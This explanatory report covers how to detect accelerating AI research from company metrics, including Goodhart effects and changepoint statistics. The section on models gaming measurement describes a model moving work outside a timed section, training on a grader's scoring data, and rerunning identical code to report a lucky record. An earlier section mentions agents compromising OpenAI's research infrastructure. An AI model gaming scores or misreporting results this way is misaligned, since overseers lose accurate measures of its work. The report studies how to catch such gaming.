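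Errors in the grader's estimates of task length are harder to spot. Suppose tasks are grouped into two bands by estimated length. The shorter band contains 50 tasks on which agents succeed 60% of the time and 50 slightly longer ones on which they succeed 40% of the time, for an average of 50%. The longer band contains 100 tasks with a success rate of 20%. Now a new grader gives slightly longer estimates, which moves the 50 tasks with the 40% success rate into the longer band. The shorter band's average rises to 60% and the longer band's to 27%, although every task has the same outcome as before.

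If OpenAI applied the updated method that EconoTimes reported to both March and October, the update can't by itself have caused the rise in OpenAI's success rates. Errors that depend on the type of task could still contribute to the rise, because researchers now delegate different work.

When the published figure is the share of labor estimates above a threshold, a change in how labor is estimated can also shift the trend. In Epoch AI's study of Codex, which covered 41 core contributors, the share of contributor-days estimated at more than 24 hours of labor rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. If the AI judge's estimates ran 20% longer, every day between 20 and 24 hours would cross that threshold. Epoch AI calls the estimates imperfect and treats them as only an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would build less or differently.

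Regrading old sessions and grading new ones with the same fixed version of the grader prevents a change of grader from bending the trend. That version can still become less accurate as agents take on work unlike anything in the original checks, so people also need to check a new random sample every month. Human graders disagree too, particularly about whether open-ended research succeeded.

OpenAI excludes unclear outcomes, which adds to the uncertainty. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Better record-keeping could shift the published rate within that range by resolving the unclear cases. Publishing the range alongside the rate would help.

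OpenAI requires at least 50 sessions and 50 users per data point. This sensibly limits noise, but a hard category appears on the chart only once enough people delegate such work, perhaps because agents have become good at it. The chart therefore omits the early failures, and any average across the visible categories shifts when a new one appears. Points just above the cutoff are still noisy. With 50 independent sessions and a true success rate of 25%, the measured rate will often be off by 6 percentage points and occasionally by 12.

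### Joining an old series to a new one

Companies will keep changing their definitions because the tools keep changing. The safest approach is to run both definitions side by side for several months. If the old count reads 80 when the new one reads 100, the analyst multiplies the earlier figures by 1.25 and joins the two series. This removes the jump at the changeover, but it assumes the ratio was also 1.25 in the past. If the new definition adds subagents, which hardly existed a year earlier, the correction will overstate the earlier figures and so understate growth.

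Recomputing the history avoids that assumption. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a series in which OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. Log-perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, around seven times as fast. Because every model was tested on the same text, a change of test can't explain the bend.

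A fixed test can still favor newer models. OpenAI kept the dataset out of training, but newer models may have trained on more code that resembles it. The chart also plots models by release date, so the line would steepen for a while if a company shortened the delay between training and release. For activity metrics, a company can recompute past values only from the usage it logged.

Even a recomputed index can have the wrong slope. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Removing benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the index's slope by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the measured fall of 0.73. The slope depends on how much better one model is than another, not only on which is better.

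### Prices and OpenAI's July climb

The list prices behind OpenAI's spending figures changed during the summer. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens and its smaller model, Luna, cost $6. On July 30, OpenAI cut Luna's price to $1.20 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Moving a job from Luna to Sol, with the same number of tokens, would have raised the job's recorded value fivefold before the cut and 25-fold after it.

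Valuing all usage at one date's prices removes the effect of price cuts, but not the effect of switching to a more expensive model. It also doesn't work for models that had no list price on that date, such as the unreleased models that researchers at AI companies often use. There is also no single correct way to adjust for falling prices. Zhu found that prices fell by about 10% a year when comparing each model with itself and by about half when adjusting for quality. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens.

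Willison described the chart of OpenAI's median spending as near zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It stayed between $150 and $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Several events fell close together that summer:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on recorded spending |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI shuts down, then restricts, a service used for training | Up, if researchers turn to coding while training is limited |
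| Late July (Willison's guess) | Staff get access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra | Up, through more use and probably a higher price |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts Luna's price by 80% | Down, for the same use |
| August 7 | OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Unclear |

The price cut can't explain the climb, since it would have lowered the bill. Better logging alone can't explain an almost fourfold rise if the records already covered most usage. Changes to the harness could have contributed, but the size of their effect is hard to guess. For scale, Yee reported in *Improved token efficiency for longer agent runs* that harness changes at the coding company Cursor cut users' token costs by 7% with no loss of quality.

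The median may have exaggerated how sudden the change was. Suppose 45% of researchers spend $1,000 a day on agents and the rest spend $150. The median is $150. If another 10% of researchers become heavy users, the median jumps to $1,000, while the average rises only 16%, from about $530 to $620. A gradual spread of heavy use would then look like an abrupt break when heavy users became the majority.

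Later data count against a single step in late July. Emberson fitted trend lines with breaks to the series and found a recent doubling time of roughly a month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The median was still rising fast in October, long after a one-time change of model should have had its full effect. The rise could still have been a series of steps, each caused by a new model.

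More expensive agent-hours also explain part of the later growth in spending. The median bill rose more than running time did, and dividing the first increase by the second suggests that an agent-hour cost roughly 2.2 times as much in October as in mid-August. On a logarithmic scale, that would account for more than half of the growth in spending. Those hours may also have been more productive, but we can't tell from spending data.

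A dated log like the one above takes little effort to keep and is hard to reconstruct later. It can rule out causes that came too late or would have moved the metric in the wrong direction. To separate causes that arrived in the same fortnight, OpenAI would need usage data by model or a record of which teams got access to Astra first.

### The security restrictions as a shock

The restrictions of July and August affected the training data more directly. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

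From July 20 to August 6, most of the remaining Astra-class computing went to testing safety and security improvements. The further 59.2% fall after August 7 therefore started from an already low level of use, mostly for these tests, so it is a poor measure of how much ordinary research was lost. OpenAI's percentages also imply that Astra-class models used only about a quarter of the chips in these workloads just before August 7, which is why a 17.2% rise in the other three quarters could offset about 85% of the fall.

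Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. This might reflect faster research, but the restrictions could also have raised the figure in two ways. Researchers whose projects stopped would have dropped out of the denominator if they ran no other experiments. And chips moved from Astra to smaller models could have run more experiments, each using less computing. OpenAI could check both by publishing the number of active experimenters and the computing used per experiment.

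Recovery from a shock can also look like an acceleration. If a metric that grows 10% a month falls 40% below its path for one month and then returns to it, growth in the month of recovery is 83%. Year-over-year growth is also inflated when it is measured from the low month. Analysts can leave out the affected months, which delays detection further, or compare the recovered level with the path from before the shock.

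Comparing the affected teams with other teams over the same dates would mislead here, because the other teams received the displaced chips. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Comparing the fall in Astra-class computing with the rise elsewhere gives a loss of 76 percentage points, although the total barely changed. Researchers at another company would make a cleaner comparison, but that company would have had its own model releases and reorganizations in the same months.

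## What happens when people or models work to the number

The trends in the previous section changed direction without anyone trying to change them. When pay, rank or reputation depends on a metric, people look for ways to raise it, and AI models do the same when their task is to improve a score. This produces a Goodhart effect, in which using a metric as a target makes it lose its meaning.

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, gave the effect its name at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, relying on relationships economists had found in past data. Those relationships broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele explains in *What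 Is Goodhart’s Law?* (1999) that the regularities the law describes are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. His examples included police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. Some officers corrupted the indicator by not recording complaints they hadn't solved. Others undermined justice by offering burglars lighter sentences for confessing to additional burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed. Research staff can likewise corrupt a metric by padding the count, or distort the research by choosing projects because they will score well.

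### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A company that wants useful software might count merged code changes as a proxy.

Under the regressional mechanism, selecting for a high score partly selects for luck. If a company promotes the team that merged the most changes last quarter, it will probably pick a team that is good but also happened to get easy tasks.

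In the extremal mechanism, the proxy goes beyond the range where it used to work. A team that merges ten changes a day probably achieves more than a team that merges two. But that is little evidence about a team whose agents merge 500 a day, which may be more than anyone can review.

The causal mechanism operates when people or models increase something that accompanies good work but doesn't produce it. Engineers with many ideas may use more AI because they have more to try. If a manager notices this and orders everyone to use more AI, usage will rise, but people may not have more ideas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be longer, training a model on a score that favors length can produce longer answers that are no better.

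The adversarial mechanism requires somebody with different goals. An engineer who wants a bonus splits one code change into five.

### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional mechanism operates even if everyone is honest, and its size is easy to calculate. Suppose each team's score is its true output plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then, on average:

true advantage = score advantage × variance of true output / (variance of true output + variance of noise)

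If true output and noise have equal variance, on average only half of a team's lead over the mean is real. Say the average team scores 100, and true output and noise each have a standard deviation of 10. Teams that score 130 have an average true output of 115. Next quarter, with new noise, they will average about 115.

This can look like an acceleration if a company gives a new AI tool to its lowest-scoring teams. Teams that scored 70 have an average true output of 85, so their average score will rise by about 21% the next quarter even if the tool does nothing. Comparing them with teams that also scored 70 but didn't get the tool would reveal the mistake.

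*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest mechanism to beat, because an analyst who knows how noisy the metric is can discount high scores accordingly. More data also helps. Averaging four quarters cuts the noise variance to one-fourth, so 80% of a team's lead is real.

The discount is unreliable when the noise includes rare, enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with normal noise the Goodhart effect is weak, and a higher score still tends to mean a better result. But if extreme values are much more common in the noise than in the true quantity, the relationship can reverse among the top scores. Token counts may have this kind of noise, since a script stuck in a loop can use far more tokens than the busiest researcher.

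### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the British government set out to cut the longest wait for inpatient treatment in England from about 18 months to six by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also published star ratings, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score for each health care organization. Managers with poor scores risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror".

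Waits fell "sharply and steadily", according to the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by the LSE (London School of Economics). But *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that found little increase in overall hospital activity. Hospitals were meeting the targets by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of patients with more urgent needs. A hospital can shorten its longest wait this way without treating more patients, because the urgent patients wait longer instead. Although long waits did fall, this was poor evidence that output had risen.

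Other targets produced similar behavior. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours. Bevan and Hood recount a voter's complaint to Tony Blair that, because of this target, many local health bodies refused to book appointments further ahead. Edwards and Black (2023) describe emergency department staff moving patients to potentially unsuitable accommodation just before they reached a four-hour limit.

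Researchers could detect this because they had more than the target figures. They could compare waits with the amount of treatment. They could also look for crowding near the target, since a threshold gives slow hospitals a reason to speed up and fast ones a reason to relax. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings or the threat of sanctions, which gave Bevan and Hood a natural experiment. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* used the same comparison for a target of reaching 75% of potentially life-threatening calls within eight minutes. A comparison between countries can show that the English regime changed the reported figures, but not how much of the change was better care and how much was manipulation, because the regime encouraged both.

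Gaming can also hide an acceleration. Soviet planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so factory managers had a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood quote the rule that a wise director would fulfill 105% of the plan but never 125%. An AI company that faces new obligations once its pace of progress doubles has a similar reason to prefer an estimate just short of doubling.

### Rewards for using AI

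In 2026 several technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Running up tokens to look productive became known as "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard of the company's 250 heaviest token users. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user accounted for 281 billion. That is about 400 times the average for Meta's roughly 85,000 employees. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The leaderboard went offline two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee chose to take it down.

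Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Even if that is accurate, an average engineer who spent as much might not gain as much. Bosworth's example was already the best engineer, which could explain the gain.

*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. The company had told them token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after getting complaints from managers about using AI too little. Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president,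 reportedly told staff: "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that new guidelines also say usage isn't the goal.

Fortune (2026) links the trend to rising costs, noting that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, considers the stories about Meta and Uber overstated. It attributes the problems there to poor incentives that it didn't find at other organizations.

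OpenAI has an employee leaderboard too, and Munis reports that its top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March. This is a reason to treat the company's agent-spending figures with care, though it doesn't show that staff pad their usage. Padding would be more likely to distort the 90th percentile than the median, because people competing for the top of a ranking are already heavy users, and a few of them using more wouldn't move the median.

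None of these reports measures how much of the usage was padding. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure it in *When Less Is More* because they had the full text of every query at a large Chinese medical-device company. The company gave its office and sales staff access to an AI assistant in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. It then required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short.

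By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. But 12% of active users' monthly totals were exactly 200, and 95% were no higher than 220. Activity surged toward the end of each month. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work. This probably underestimates the padding, since employees could also fill the quota with pointless questions about work.

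In July the company halved the target, but its branches adopted the change at different times, and 15 kept the old target until at least December. This let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, about 26 of them repeated or off-task. The fall in other queries was too small to distinguish from zero.

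Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff whose results the researchers could observe. These staff worked in only eight branches, so the exact figure is less certain than the result for queries. Still, an analyst who used query counts as a proxy for productivity would have reported a decline while sales were improving.

### When models game the measurement

The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial gaming out of its experiments because its models weren't capable of it, but warned that later models might be. By April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview described two tricks that the company had not seen before in its research tests.

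One occurred in the test where a model speeds up code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation into an existing function that ran outside the timed section, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and a model moves 90 seconds of work outside the timer. The recorded time falls to 10 seconds, a tenfold speed-up, but the program still takes 100 seconds to run.

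In the other trick, the model was given a forecasting task, found the data the grader used for scoring, and trained its forecaster on them. Campbell described much the same behavior in an American school experiment, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test.

Anthropic excluded trials it flagged for cheating from the roughly 52-fold speed-up it published for Mythos Preview, and people checked the highest-scoring trials. Undetected cheating could still distort the trend. If a new model is the first to discover a trick, the score jumps when that model arrives, which is also when a real improvement would appear, so the date of the jump can't show which of the two caused it.

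Anthropic saw a second kind of gaming in its internal use of Mythos Preview. After optimizing some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with names such as "grind", in which it reran identical code to get a lucky timing. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST". Anthropic estimated that this run was about two standard deviations below normal. If the noise is normally distributed, 160 runs should produce three or four results at least that low. Agents have also chased noise on the NanoGPT task, where the goal is to train a small language model faster.

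Such reruns can inflate measured research output in two ways. They add 160 to the count of experiments, though one careful benchmark would have provided the same information. They also create an apparent improvement of 1.4%. If ten projects each reported a gain of that size and the company compounded the gains, it would claim a 15% improvement that didn't exist.

Cheaper agents make the problem worse by making it affordable to repeat runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 10 runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A company that tracks its record results could therefore appear to make progress simply because its agents do more runs.

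### Tests for a Goodhart effect

One test is to compare the target with a companion metric, a related number that nobody is rewarded for. At the medical-device company, queries fell while sales rose. In English hospitals, long waits fell while activity barely changed. An AI company could compare token use with the number of experiments whose results another team later uses.

A gap between the two metrics can have causes other than gaming. Either padding or a shortage of chips could explain why agent use at OpenAI grew faster than experiments per researcher. The companion metric also has to stay unrewarded. If managers begin to rank teams by reused experiments, teams will start reusing one another's experiments to improve their rank.

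Another sign is bunching, an unusual number of results at or just past a threshold. Exactly 200 was the total in 12% of the monthly results, and there would be no reason for that if staff used an AI assistant only when it helped. The best evidence is a spike that moves when the threshold does. After branches of the medical-device company switched to the lower target, the spike moved to 100, which was the exact total for 11% of active users.

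Bunching shows that the target changed behavior, but not how much of the activity was useless. Someone might ask 180 useful questions and then 20 more just to reach 200. Bunching also appears only when there is a threshold. A leaderboard has none, since every extra token can improve someone's rank, so analysts would do better to read a sample of the heaviest users' sessions.

Measuring again can expose both luck and manipulation. Running Mythos Preview's code another 50 times and taking the median would give about 7.58 microseconds, which would not be a new record. Timing the whole program would catch work that a model had moved outside the timer, and fresh data would catch a forecaster trained on the grader's answers. The new measurement must be one the person or model couldn't prepare for. Repeating a flawed test exactly will reproduce the flaw, including when developers have trained a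 model toward a benchmark.

A gain that shrinks on re-measurement doesn't imply cheating. Teams picked for a score of 130 fall back to about 115 even if they are honest. To find gaming, an analyst has to look for a larger fall than noise alone would cause.

### Imperfect targets can still raise output

A rise can be partly real even when people had a reason to inflate it. English patients did wait less time for operations, and a company that picks teams scoring 130 still gets teams that are 15 points better than average. At the medical-device company, 69% of the queries under the higher target were neither repeats nor off-task, and most of the assistant's users had not used it before the mandate. The rise in sales doesn't show that the company would have done better with no target, because the study compared a target of 200 with a target of 100.

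It helps to estimate how much of a rise gaming could explain. If padding grows from nothing to 31% of all queries, it inflates the count by 45%. Over six months, that adds about 6.4% a month, so real growth of 10% a month would look like 17% and could easily cause a false alarm. Once padding settles at a constant share, measured growth returns to the real rate, so padding causes a one-time step in the count, not a lasting acceleration.

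Padding alone could cause a tenfold rise only if it reached 90% of the total. That is hard to imagine for questions that employees type themselves, but much easier for agents, because one person can leave a script running all weekend.

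## Statistical tests for a change in trend

Even if nobody pads a metric or changes its definition, noise alone can make its trend appear to bend. Statisticians call the date of a real change a changepoint, and they use two kinds of methods to find one. Retrospective methods search a finished series, which suits an annual review. Early warning of an acceleration requires online methods, which update with each new reading and raise an alarm when they detect a change.

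### Fitting a line that bends

The simplest model of an acceleration is a straight line on a logarithmic chart that gets steeper on one date:

ln y(t) = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ) + noise

Here y(t) is the metric in month t, and τ is the changepoint. The third term is zero before τ, so the line has slope b until τ and b + d afterward. In the example from the first section, where growth rises from 10% to 15% a month, b is ln 1.10, or 0.0953, and d is ln 1.15 − ln 1.10, or 0.0445.

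The two pieces of this line have to meet at τ. If the series made a one-time step, the line can only fit it by changing slope, which an analyst may mistake for a real change in trend. Adding a term that is zero before τ and constant afterwards lets the line jump at τ, so the fit can estimate the step and the change in slope separately.

Sometimes the analyst knows the date to test, perhaps because staff got a new model that day. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this case in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then a separate line to each part. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is more than noise would produce:

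F = [(SSR of one line − SSR of two lines) / 2] / [SSR of two lines / (n − 4)]

SSR is the sum of the squared residuals, which are the gaps between the readings and the fitted line, and n is the number of readings. The second line adds two parameters, for a total of four. Suppose that over 24 monthly readings the SSR falls from 0.90 with one line to 0.60 with two. F is then (0.30 / 2) / (0.60 / 20), or 5.0. Without a real change, F would exceed 3.5 only 5% of the time, so this result would normally count as significant.

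The two lines fitted in a Chow test need not meet, so a one-time jump in level also produces a high F statistic. The analyst still has to compare the slopes before concluding that growth has sped up.

### Searching for the date

More often nobody knows the date, so the analyst tries every plausible month and keeps the one with the highest F. Even if nothing changed, the best of 16 tries will exceed 3.5 far more than 5% of the time. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated the threshold needed to correct for the search. When two parameters can change and the search covers the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold for F rises from 3.0 to about 5.9. The F of 5.0 in the example would therefore be significant only if the analyst had named the date beforehand.

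Andrews's figures are for models without a time trend. For a trend line, an analyst can find the threshold by simulation. They fit a single straight line to the data, generate a few thousand artificial series by adding noise to that line, and find the changepoint with the highest F in each series. The threshold is the value that this highest F exceeds in only 5% of the series.

Leaving out the ends of the series is a serious drawback for detecting a recent acceleration. In a 24-month series, the excluded 15% at each end covers almost four months. There are too few readings near the end to fit a second line reliably, so a retrospective search is weakest at detecting the recent changes that an early warning would need to catch.

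### More than one change

OpenAI's agent spending climbed, leveled off and climbed again, so a model with a single change in trend is too simple. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard approach for finding multiple changes in economic data in 1998. It finds the best dates for one change, then for two, and so on, stopping when another change improves the fit no more than noise would.

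Another approach charges a fixed penalty for every change and minimizes the total of misfit and penalties. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe several ways to do this. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than eight million ways to divide 24 readings into consecutive segments. A method called optimal partitioning avoids most of this work. Once the date of the last change is fixed, the best way to divide the earlier readings doesn't depend on anything that came later. The method can therefore go through the series one reading at a time and store the lowest total so far:

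B(s) = the minimum, over all t before s, of B(t) + misfit of readings t + 1 to s + penalty

The calculation starts with B(0) equal to minus the penalty, so that the first segment incurs no net penalty. For example, a metric might grow by 9%, 10%, 11%, 15%, 16% and 14% over six months. In this example, the misfit of a segment is the sum of squared differences between its values and their mean, and the penalty is 6.

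| Month | Growth | Total with no change | Lowest total, B | Last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 3 | 11% | 2 | 2 | None |
| 4 | 15% | 20.75 | 8 | After month 3 |
| 5 | 16% | 38.8 | 8.5 | After month 3 |
| 6 | 14% | 41.5 | 10 | After month 3 |

In month 4, keeping all the readings in one segment gives an error of 20.75. Placing a change after month 3 lowers the total to 8, made up of an error of 2 for the first three months, no error for the single new reading, and a penalty of 6. The same change remains the best choice in months 5 and 6.

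Killick and colleagues' own method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), gets the same answer with fewer comparisons. It discards a date t once B(t) plus the misfit from t to a later date s is at least as large as B(s), because a last change at s will then always be at least as good as one at t. For a change after month 2, the sum in month 4 is 0.5 + 8 = 8.5, which is more than B(4) = 8, so PELT discards it. It discards the start of the series and month 1 for the same reason. In month 5, PELT therefore compares two candidates instead of five.

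PELT saves a trivial amount of time on two years of monthly data, but the saving becomes useful for daily logs of many metrics or for simulations that repeat the search thousands of times. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) mentions applications to DNA sequences, physiological signals and oceanographic data. PELT's running time grows in proportion to the length of the series only if longer series contain more changes. When PELT can't discard any dates, the time grows with the square of the length.

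An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single split and then tries to split each part again. Killick and colleagues found it faster than PELT but substantially less accurate. Binary segmentation can miss a temporary surge. Suppose growth is 10% for three months, 16% for two and 10% for three more, and the penalty is 12 per change. The best single split reduces the misfit from 54 to 43, which is less than the penalty, so binary segmentation stops without finding a change. Splitting at both changes would reduce the misfit by 54, more than the total penalty of 24.

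The penalty largely determines how many changes the search finds. In the six-month example, a penalty above 37.5 would give no change, while one below 1.5 would divide each half again. A common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, sets the penalty to the number of parameters each change adds times the logarithm of the number of readings. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) instead runs the search over a range of penalties. A change found throughout a wide range is more credible than one found at a single penalty.

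In its basic form, PELT fits each segment independently, so it can't require the pieces of a trend line to meet. Analysts can run it on monthly growth rates instead, as in the example, but these are noisier than the metric itself. Independent noise of about 15% in each month's reading produces noise of about 21 percentage points in the growth rate, because the growth rate depends on two readings. A shift in monthly growth from 10% to 15% would be very hard to see in such data. For small accelerations, fitting a bent line to the logarithm of the metric works better.

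### Watching readings as they arrive

The oldest online method is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for the American telephone industry in the 1920s. The analyst draws a limit above the expected path, usually at three standard deviations, and investigates any reading beyond it. The alarm rule in the first section was a control chart. Its weakness is that the limit is applied to each reading separately, so six readings in a row could each be 1.5 standard deviations high without triggering an alarm.

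The British statistician E. S. Page addressed this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how many standard deviations the reading is above the expected path. The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the sum drift back toward zero when nothing has changed. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a chosen limit h. In the following run, growth has risen from 10% to 15%, the noise is 0.15 in logs (about 15%), and h is 5.

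| Month after the change | Reading, z | z − 0.5 | Sum, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes in month 7, although no single reading reaches the three-sigma limit of a control chart. The last month in which the sum was zero gives a rough date for the change, which here is month 2, two months late.

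Analysts compare such rules by their average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed, since any alarm is then false, and short after a real change, when it measures the delay in detection. A control chart with only an upper limit at three standard deviations has an average run length of 741 without a change and 44 after a lasting jump of one standard deviation. The CUSUM with h at 5 has average run lengths of about 930 and 10.4, so it gives fewer false alarms and detects this jump four times as fast. The control chart is slightly faster for very large jumps, which it usually detects within the first reading or two.

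Raising h lengthens both waits, but by very different amounts:

| Limit, h | Months per false alarm | Months to detect a jump of one standard deviation | Months to detect the shift from 10% to 15%, if the noise happened to be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 7 |

Each step up in the limit roughly triples the average time between false alarms but adds at most two months to the average delay. That favors a fairly high limit, though how high depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Actual times also vary widely around these averages. Even if false alarms occur every 118 months on average, the chance of one in the first year is about 10%.

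Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability that a change has happened. Their method tracks the run length, which in this context means the number of readings since the last changepoint. With each new reading, the current run either grows by one or ends and restarts at zero. The method updates the probability of every possible run length:

new probability ∝ Σ (chance of this step × how well the old run predicted the reading × old probability)

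The sum covers all previous run lengths. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with deriving the same approach independently in 2007.

The calculated probability that growth has sped up depends on how often the analyst assumes such changes occur. Suppose the assumed chance of a change is 2% each month, and three readings in a row are each six times as likely if growth has just sped up as if it hasn't. The odds of a change rise from 2:98 to 432:98, a probability of about 82%. This ignores the chance of further changes. With an assumed rate of 0.5%, the same readings would give only 52%, so the analyst should publish the assumed rate with the result.

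The current trend may have started long before monitoring began. *A Review of Changepoint Detection Models* (2019) accounts for this by making the initial probability of each run length proportional to the chance that a run lasts longer than that. The analyst also has to choose a model for the data within a run. For a growing metric, this should be a rising line, because a constant-mean model would treat steady growth as repeated changes.

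### How long detection takes

The shortest possible delay comes from an idealized case, in which the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change, and the noise in each month is independent. The best estimate of the slope change, d, gives more weight to later months, where the gap between the old and new paths is wider:

estimate of d = Σ (t × gap in month t) / Σ t²

If the noise has standard deviation σ, this estimate has a standard error of σ / √(Σ t²). Dividing the true slope change by the standard error gives the average value of the test statistic:

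z = d × √(Σ t²) / σ

For the shift from 10% to 15%, d is 0.0445. With σ at 0.15, z is 0.0445 × √30 / 0.15 = 1.6 after four months and 0.0445 × √55 / 0.15 = 2.2 after five, which passes a common significance threshold of 2. With σ at 0.30, z is 1.8 after seven months and passes 2 in the eighth.

The test statistic grows roughly with the 1.5th power of time since the change, because the gap between the old and new trends keeps widening. Halving the noise therefore shortens the detection delay by a little over a third, while doubling it lengthens the delay by about 60%.

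These are average values, and in any real series noise will move the statistic above or below them. With noise of 0.15, the statistic has only a 58% chance of exceeding 2 in the fifth month. For a 90% chance, the analyst has to wait seven months, or eleven if the noise is 0.30.

If the date is unknown, the analyst will search over dates and needs a higher threshold. Moving the bend by a month hardly changes the fitted line, so the correction is milder than in Andrews's case, and a threshold of roughly 2.5 keeps the false-alarm rate about where it was. A threshold of 3 leaves some room for checking again every month. The delay grows much more if the analyst also has to estimate the old trend, here from 24 months of earlier data:

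| Threshold | Old trend known, noise 0.15 | Old trend known, noise 0.30 | Old trend estimated, noise 0.15 | Old trend estimated, noise 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 8 months | 7 months | 13 months |
| 2.5 | 6 months | 9 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 11 months | 9 months | 20 months |

With only 12 months of history, passing even a threshold of 2 takes nine months at the lower noise level and 28 at the higher one. A company that wants to detect an acceleration next year should start keeping consistent records now, because records made after the change can't replace a missing baseline.

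### What breaks the tests

All of these delays depend on the assumption that one month's noise is independent of the next, but real noise often persists. A deadline can raise activity for two months, and a chip shortage can depress it for a quarter. If the correlation between neighboring months is 0.5, the standard error after five months is 43% larger than the formula gives, and the z of 2.2 falls to about 1.5. The false-alarm rate for a single test at a threshold of 2 rises from 2.3% to about 8%. For the same reason, switching from monthly to daily data gives much less than 30 times as much information. Analysts can correct for this by estimating the correlation or simulating noise that persists in the same way.

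An analyst with very few readings can't estimate the noise well. Fitting a bent line means estimating four quantities when the date of the bend is also chosen from the data, so eight monthly readings leave only four degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The 5% threshold for a single t-test then rises from about 2 to 2.8, and correcting for the search over dates raises it further.

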